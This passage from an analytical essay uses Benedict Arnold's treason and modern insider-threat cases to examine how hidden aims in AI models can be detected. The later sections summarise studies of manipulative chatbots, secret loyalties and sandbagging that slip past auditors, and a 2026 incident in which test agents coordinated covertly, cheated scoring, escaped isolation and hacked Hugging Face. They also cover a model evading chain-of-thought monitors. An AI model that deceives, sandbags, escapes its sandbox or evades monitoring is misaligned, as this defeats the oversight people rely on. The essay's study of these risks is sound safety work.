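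The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study of lie-detector tests for American security staff, has the same difficulty with modern spies. It counts one major spy caught in the FBI among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. Even if the true number of spies were ten times as high, the rate would be only one in 10,000. So an investigator can be fairly confident that serious betrayal is rare but have no good idea what share of it goes undiscovered.

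### How knowing the ending changes the signs

Anyone who reads about Arnold's woodcutters today already knows that he was a traitor. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reported that people who know how an event ended consider that ending more likely than they otherwise would, an effect called hindsight bias, and that they largely fail to notice it. In one of the experiments, which Heuer describes in a chapter the CIA published in 1999, groups of 20 people read the same short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Readers who did not know the result gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of winning and the Gurkhas 21.3 percent. Those who had read that the British won gave the British 57.2 percent, and those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave the Gurkhas 38.4 percent. Knowing the supposed ending also changed which facts readers thought were relevant.

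Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues found a clear effect among 890 people in 2021. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may describe the same data. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of what they had expected shifted towards what happened, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable after it happened than before. The bias is probably real, but it is unlikely to double every judgement. The shift in memory matters most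 here, because several of Arnold's contemporaries claimed after his flight that they had suspected him all along.

Warning people about the bias did not help in the experiments Heuer describes. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) describes a more promising technique, in which people who know the outcome explain how a different one could have come about. For example, one could imagine that Robert Howe had been the traitor. Like Arnold, he made his headquarters across the river from the forts and used Joshua Hett Smith to get news from New York. He also took the whole garrison off its posts to refloat the chain, and left some of the defences in poor condition. A biographer could make all of this look sinister, but as far as anyone knows, Howe was loyal.

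### Warning signs in modern insider cases

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases in which trusted employees, guards or officers turned on their organisations, as lessons for managers of nuclear sites. Some of the warning signs were much plainer than Arnold's. Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years before he shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009.

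Hasan's superiors had practical reasons to do nothing. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the army was short of psychiatrists, and he would soon be another base's responsibility. The army kept detailed files on his conduct at each post but destroyed them when he moved on, and the evaluations that followed him were all positive. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew of his emails to a foreign terrorist, and each thought the other was monitoring them.

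Parsons and Tallmadge similarly each knew something about "John Anderson", and nobody put the facts together. But Hasan's remarks were alarming on their own. Better reporting might well have stopped him, while at West Point someone would also have had to work out what the reports meant.

Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of sabotage by computer staff, in which 97 percent of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. How strongly this supports watching people who cause concern depends on the likelihood ratio, which also requires the figure for innocent employees. If half of them worry a colleague at some time, the ratio is just under 2. The same study found that 92 percent of the cases followed a setback such as a dispute, demotion or dismissal, but this is hard to use without knowing how many loyal employees had one. Arnold's reprimand and lost seniority are similarly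 hard to interpret without knowing how many other officers had such disappointments and stayed loyal.

### What could have told a traitor from a loyal commander

A good check looks for something that a loyal commander would do and a traitor would avoid. An independent inspector could have learned more about Arnold by sounding an unexpected alarm and timing how long the men took to fill the redoubts than by walking round the walls. About half the militia were away from the forts on 13 September, so the outer works would have stayed partly empty. A loyal commander would have been embarrassed and called some men back. Arnold could have called men back too, to keep up appearances, but that would have made the fortress harder to take.

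The alarm would have had to be a surprise. Bunn and Sagan describe mock attacks at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee. The guard company's managers told their officers up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. The guards scored "outstanding" and the company collected $2.2 million in bonuses. But surprise drills tire soldiers and interrupt work, and at a post expecting a real attack somebody might have opened fire. Washington would also have had to spare a senior officer he trusted, and in September 1780 Arnold was probably one of the officers he trusted.

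Washington could instead have set a minimum garrison and required the commander to ask before going below it. Arnold had at most 826 militia at hand on 13 September, and the six works on the land side needed 1,338 men, so he would have broken any limit set near that number. Washington could then have ordered several hundred men back from New Windsor and Fishkill without deciding whether Arnold was loyal, since their return would have strengthened the fortress in either case. A 3 percent chance of treason would have made it reasonable to recall the men but not to arrest Arnold.

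The limit would have meant less firewood. Even with every absent man back, Arnold would have had few militia beyond the limit for other jobs, so Washington would probably have had to set it lower. Washington would also have needed someone else to count the men, because Arnold wrote the returns. Even a daily count would not have stopped Arnold from sending the garrison into the hills once the British approached.

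A second signature could have helped most at that last step. If orders emptying the main forts had needed Colonel Lamb's consent, the plan would have depended on persuading an officer who had already objected to the weak garrison. Passes for unnamed agents could also have required a second officer's approval, so that someone besides Arnold knew how the visits were connected. But a commander under attack may have only minutes to move his troops, and a rule that makes him find a colleague first could lose the fortress. A second signer would also have learned the identity of genuine spies, a risk Lafayette was unwilling to take even with a major general.

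Requiring two people to cooperate can also fail as a safeguard. Bunn and Sagan describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. Thieves held the managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. Arnold would have had an easier way to get Lamb's cooperation, since Lamb was his subordinate. For the safeguard to work, the second officer would have needed to answer to Washington and to be safe from Arnold if he refused.

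Given a way to report oddities to headquarters without going through Arnold, Lamb and the aides might also have used it. Answering a routine request for observations would have been easier for them than complaining to Washington about their general. Somebody at headquarters could then have noticed that Parsons and Tallmadge had both come across a John Anderson. That would have been much stronger evidence against Arnold than another complaint about woodcutters, because the two innocent stories about Anderson did not agree.

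Requiring people to report suspicious behaviour does not guarantee that they will. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and, according to Bunn and Sagan, told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them did. Yemen later arrested him over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda.

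Too many reports can be as bad as too few. When the Y-12 nuclear site installed a new intrusion detector, it produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards grew tired of checking them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and were hammering on a building that stored weapons-grade uranium before anyone responded. The Continental Army was full of quarrels over rank and money, so Washington's staff would have received many spiteful reports along with any useful ones.

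### The cost to loyal officers

The National Research Council calculated what would happen if an organisation gave a lie-detector test to 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed a test more accurate than any it expected to see in real use. CBS News gives the results for two settings. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,606 innocent people also fail, or about 200 for every spy caught. A stricter standard of proof reduces the innocent failures to 39 but catches only two spies. A spy is about 5 times as likely as an innocent employee to fail at the first setting, and about 50 times as likely at the second.

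At the first setting, an army with 50 generals would wrongly suspect about eight of them, though at the same base rate probably none of the 50 would be a traitor. Losing eight generals to suspicion could do as much harm as a spy. The Council also warns that constant screening lowers morale, drives good people away and gives false confidence in those who pass.

Suspicion may even create the problem it is meant to find. Pennsylvania's council published its charges against Arnold three months before he approached the British. Some of the charges were sound, and he had other motives, so nobody can say that the charges made him a traitor. But an officer who has just lost his reputation to a false accusation has one more reason to listen to an offer. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, took home highly classified files and faced charges of stealing weapon designs to share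 with China. Prosecutors never proved this in court, and Bunn and Sagan note that the judge eventually apologised to Lee for his treatment. Lee had broken security rules, but the investigators may have been wrong about why.

It makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. An odd detachment of troops might justify a question or an order to bring them back, and two conflicting stories about the same visitor might justify a private inquiry. Only something like the papers in André's stockings would justify an arrest.

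### What one case can and cannot prove

Arnold was one man in an unusual war, so his case may not support a general rule. Armies no longer depend on couriers, and few commanders have had so much freedom so close to the enemy. Bunn and Sagan accept that each of their cases is unique, but argue that the same organisational failings recur in many settings. They chose cases in which protection had failed, so their evidence, like Arnold's story, cannot show how often the same failings did no harm or how often ordinary checks worked.

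The objection defeats any claim about rates. We cannot learn from Arnold's case what share of traitors get caught, how common they are, or which of the four checks would catch the most. The objection is much weaker against the argument about likelihood ratios, which is arithmetic and does not depend on his case. The case adds an example of someone exploiting the problem. One example is also enough to refute the belief that experienced officers who see a traitor every day are bound to recognise him.

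Measuring a detection rate requires someone who knows the right answer. A general could have had a trusted officer try to pass a false agent through the lines at ten posts and counted how many let the agent through, though this would have tested the sentries more than the army's ability to detect treason. Researchers who give an AI model a hidden aim and ask others to find it can also count the misses, because they know what they hid.

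## Tests of whether people can catch an AI system's hidden aim

Suppose a company asks an AI system how to cut its warehouse costs. The system recommends closing one site, delaying repairs at another and signing a long contract with one supplier. It gives a sensible reason for each step, and an honest consultant might have recommended any of them. But if the system has a hidden objective, such as making money for the supplier, the steps together could leave the company dependent on that supplier. A manager who cannot check the whole plan is in much the same position as Colonel Lamb, who could see that the garrison was weak but could not show that any one order was dishonest.

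A developer may accidentally give an AI system a hidden aim during training, or a business that offers the system to the public may write one into its instructions. Researchers who study the problem usually plant the aim themselves. They do not mention Arnold, so the comparisons with West Point are based only on similarities between the facts.

### Taking advice from a manipulative chatbot

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they chose from a short list. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer each person towards a harmful belief about that topic. For instance, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It used at most one manipulative tactic in each reply, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and backed off when the person resisted.

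Before and after the conversation, participants rated the truth of a statement about the topic from 0 to 100. Those who got no warning moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief in seven to ten messages. The others saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, and from then on the screen labelled each manipulative reply and offered an explanation of the aim behind it. This group moved an average of only 3.3 points. Individual results varied widely in both groups, but a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

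People who saw no warnings rated the advice 4.3 out of 7 for bias on average, but they rated the chatbot's good intentions 5.0, compared with 3.5 among those who saw the warnings. Some may have noticed a slant without suspecting a hidden aim, much as Varick noticed Arnold's disreputable friend but apparently did not suspect treason.

Even people who received warnings seldom questioned the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages these people sent, including those from before the first warning. In 40.5 percent of the messages, people put up no resistance. In 28.4 percent they argued with what the chatbot had said, and in only 4.6 percent they challenged its motives. Lamb and Livingston likewise disputed Arnold's decisions about work parties and guns without asking what he was trying to achieve.

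The warnings worked well, but they were unrealistically good because the interface read the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which named the tactic and the aim, so it did not have to detect any manipulation. It was as if Arnold had attached a note to each order explaining how it would help Sir Henry Clinton. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Every participant also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have suspected an honest one, which we would have to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.

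In an earlier experiment, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants described their impression of an AI adviser in their own words. The researchers counted how many mentioned signs of manipulation, such as an ulterior motive, and compared the shares for different kinds of adviser. An open question is a better test of suspicion than asking people whether the adviser manipulated them, because the direct question would suggest the idea to them.

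### Searching for a secret loyalty

Specialists who audit a model can ask it far more questions than an ordinary user would, but they may still miss a hidden aim. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied models with a secret loyalty to one politician. The models behaved like ordinary assistants unless a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, in which case the models encouraged the user to act.

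The auditors questioned the models in five ways, using ten prepared prompts for each and trying every prompt three times. They found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what would trigger it. When they knew which politician the model served, asking directly about the loyalty worked best, but it succeeded in at most 17 percent of attempts. An automated auditor that held its own conversations with the models did no better when it wasn't told the politician's name.

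If Washington had told an inspector to find out whether Arnold was working for Sir Henry Clinton, the inspector would likewise have looked at boats, passes and letters instead of counting woodcutters.

Auditors could test each plausible beneficiary in turn, but Lamerton and Roger warn that trying each one with every possible trigger would soon become impractical. A model with no planted loyalty can also appear to have one. When the automated auditor was given both the politician and the trigger, the smallest model with the planted loyalty gave answers that looked loyal in 40 percent of 20 conversations. The same model without the planted loyalty gave such answers in 70 percent.

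The auditors may have failed partly because the models showed the loyalty inconsistently. It appeared in about 70 percent of conversations designed to bring it out, but much less reliably in conversations with the automated auditor. A behaviour that rarely appears is hard to find, though it also does less harm.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 sample conversations from each set of training data and rated how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight taught the secret loyalty, five of the seven with the highest rating taught it. When only one in 32 did, one of the three with the highest rating taught it. These numbers are small, and Lamerton and Roger expect that a skilled attacker could disguise the data, but a single bad example is enough to start an investigation. The nearest equivalent in Arnold's case is his correspondence with André, which recorded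 how he came to serve the British. Washington never saw it.

### Which methods of questioning work

In 2025 Marks and colleagues had four teams look for a model's planted objective, which was to exploit the system that scored its answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the teams found it. Human teams are hard to assemble, and they cannot repeat the search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator on 56 models instead.

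Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to confess it. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
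|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A way to adjust the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A helper that wrote many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that gave the model many pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

Having a model write the user's messages can point to the users it treats differently. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it had two of these models write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how each model treated such users, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts with one model and 14 of 16 with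 the other.

Some models became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The other auditor reported this accurately, but the investigator mistook it for a habit of telling users what they wanted to hear and missed the planted behaviour. Arnold's aides probably made a similar mistake when they attributed what they saw to greed.

The adjustment towards honesty did harm because the models often confessed to faults they did not have, which wasted the investigator's time. The 58 percent success rate depends heavily on the easier models. On the hardest group of models, success averaged 22.2 percent across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

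### Accusing innocent models

Every model in *AuditBench* had something hidden in it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task by including innocent models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly in a test. A team led from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, prepared five models for other researchers to judge. Two underperformed on some tests unless given a password. The other three were innocent but had odd habits that might mislead the judges, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

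The judges spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models. They caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models. On those figures, an accused model was, if anything, more likely to be innocent than one that was not accused, though five models are far too few to establish a rate.

Taylor and colleagues then gave the judges up to 80 more person-hours and let them train the models. The judges found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer brought the sandbaggers up to their full ability. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

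Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for now to remove possible sandbagging, even though it is a poor test of whether a model is sandbagging.

### How the July intrusion came to light

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws, with the usual safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

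*How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, by Shivam, summarises findings by OpenAI and METR, an independent research organisation. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for ways to cheat the scoring system.

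In its first public account of the intrusion, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models so fixed on solving a test that they went to extreme lengths to get the answers. Nobody had approved a reasonable-looking recommendation that secretly served another end. The intrusion is therefore poor evidence of whether people can recognise a subverted plan, but it shows how one company learned what its own agents had done.

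Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. In the opening of its statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, it said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about agents taking control of OpenAI's own systems. At that point OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face.

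On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had separate evidence of the same incident, as Parsons and Tallmadge had each come across "John Anderson", but unlike the two men, the companies compared what they knew.

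OpenAI wrote in its July account that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report shows that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned different activity by the agents. OpenAI might well have found the intrusion eventually, but Hugging Face's announcement gave it something to match the credentials against.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the internet. The agents were using Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software, to get online and to leave each other messages. OpenAI took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it in early July, but by 8 July the agents were passing messages through it again.

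Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Even allowing for that, the warning in May was fairly plain, because a model getting out of an isolated environment is much harder to explain innocently than Arnold sending men to cut wood.

METR and Redwood Research, another independent organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their assignment did not include how OpenAI handled the warnings in May.

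### What Arnold needed and an AI system may not

Arnold needed couriers, a meeting and papers, and the papers exposed him. An AI system with a hidden aim of getting a company to choose the wrong supplier may need none of these, because the company would carry out the plan itself. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the chatbot changed people's beliefs in a single conversation without outside help, so there was no messenger to intercept.

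Some hidden aims would still require outside contact. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers that Hugging Face might hold, so they needed internet access, stolen credentials and somewhere to store files. These left traces that investigators could follow. A system that has to send secrets to someone or coordinate with other systems is vulnerable to discovery in much the same way as Arnold was.

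Developers can also ask a model the warehouse question a hundred times, changing only the supplier's name. If the model keeps recommending the same supplier whatever its prices, that is hard to explain as an honest attempt to save money. Washington had no comparable test, because he could not replay August 1780 without the British offer and see whether Arnold still sent men to New Windsor. Lamerton and Roger made a similar substitution in their audits, replacing the politician with four others. The real beneficiary stood out on three of the four measures, but only when the auditor already knew whom to test and what would trigger the loyalty.

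Examining a model's internals can help too. With one of the *AuditBench* models that had a hidden bias against laws regulating AI, ordinary chat revealed the bias in only 1 of 16 attempts. A tool that picks out recognisable concepts in the model's internal activity raised this to 8. But on models with the stronger training against confession, tools of this kind made the investigator slightly worse on average. Taylor and colleagues used probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the innocent models' odd habits also triggered them.

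Finding a hidden aim in one copy of a model also tells investigators more than catching one traitor does. Arnold's exposure did not lead the Americans to Samuel Wallis, but every identical copy of a model is likely to share its hidden aim. However, a customer who can only chat with the model cannot inspect its training data or internals, and so is closer to Washington's position than to the developer's.

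Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use monitors to check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misconduct. It is their closest equivalent to Arnold's private letters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

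These results show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do, because they come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's fuller safety report as saying that its standard tests show a decline in how well the model can be monitored, and that the company ran tests both with and without encouraging evasion. If a model misbehaves less but also reveals less when it does, it is less reassuring than before when monitors find nothing wrong.

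OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in text about something else, as Arnold did in his letters about trade. The company therefore thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning. If so, a model with a complicated secret plan would still have to write some of it down, as Arnold had to give André papers about the fortress. But a reader could miss what the text meant, as General Parsons did when he read one of Arnold's letters and saw nothing wrong.

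Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers several times before producing text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who warned that other companies might take such designs further even if OpenAI did not. Several safety experts feared that people would eventually be unable to read any of a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it wants to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring, but it concluded from the Astra results that auditors need methods that do not depend on reading that reasoning.
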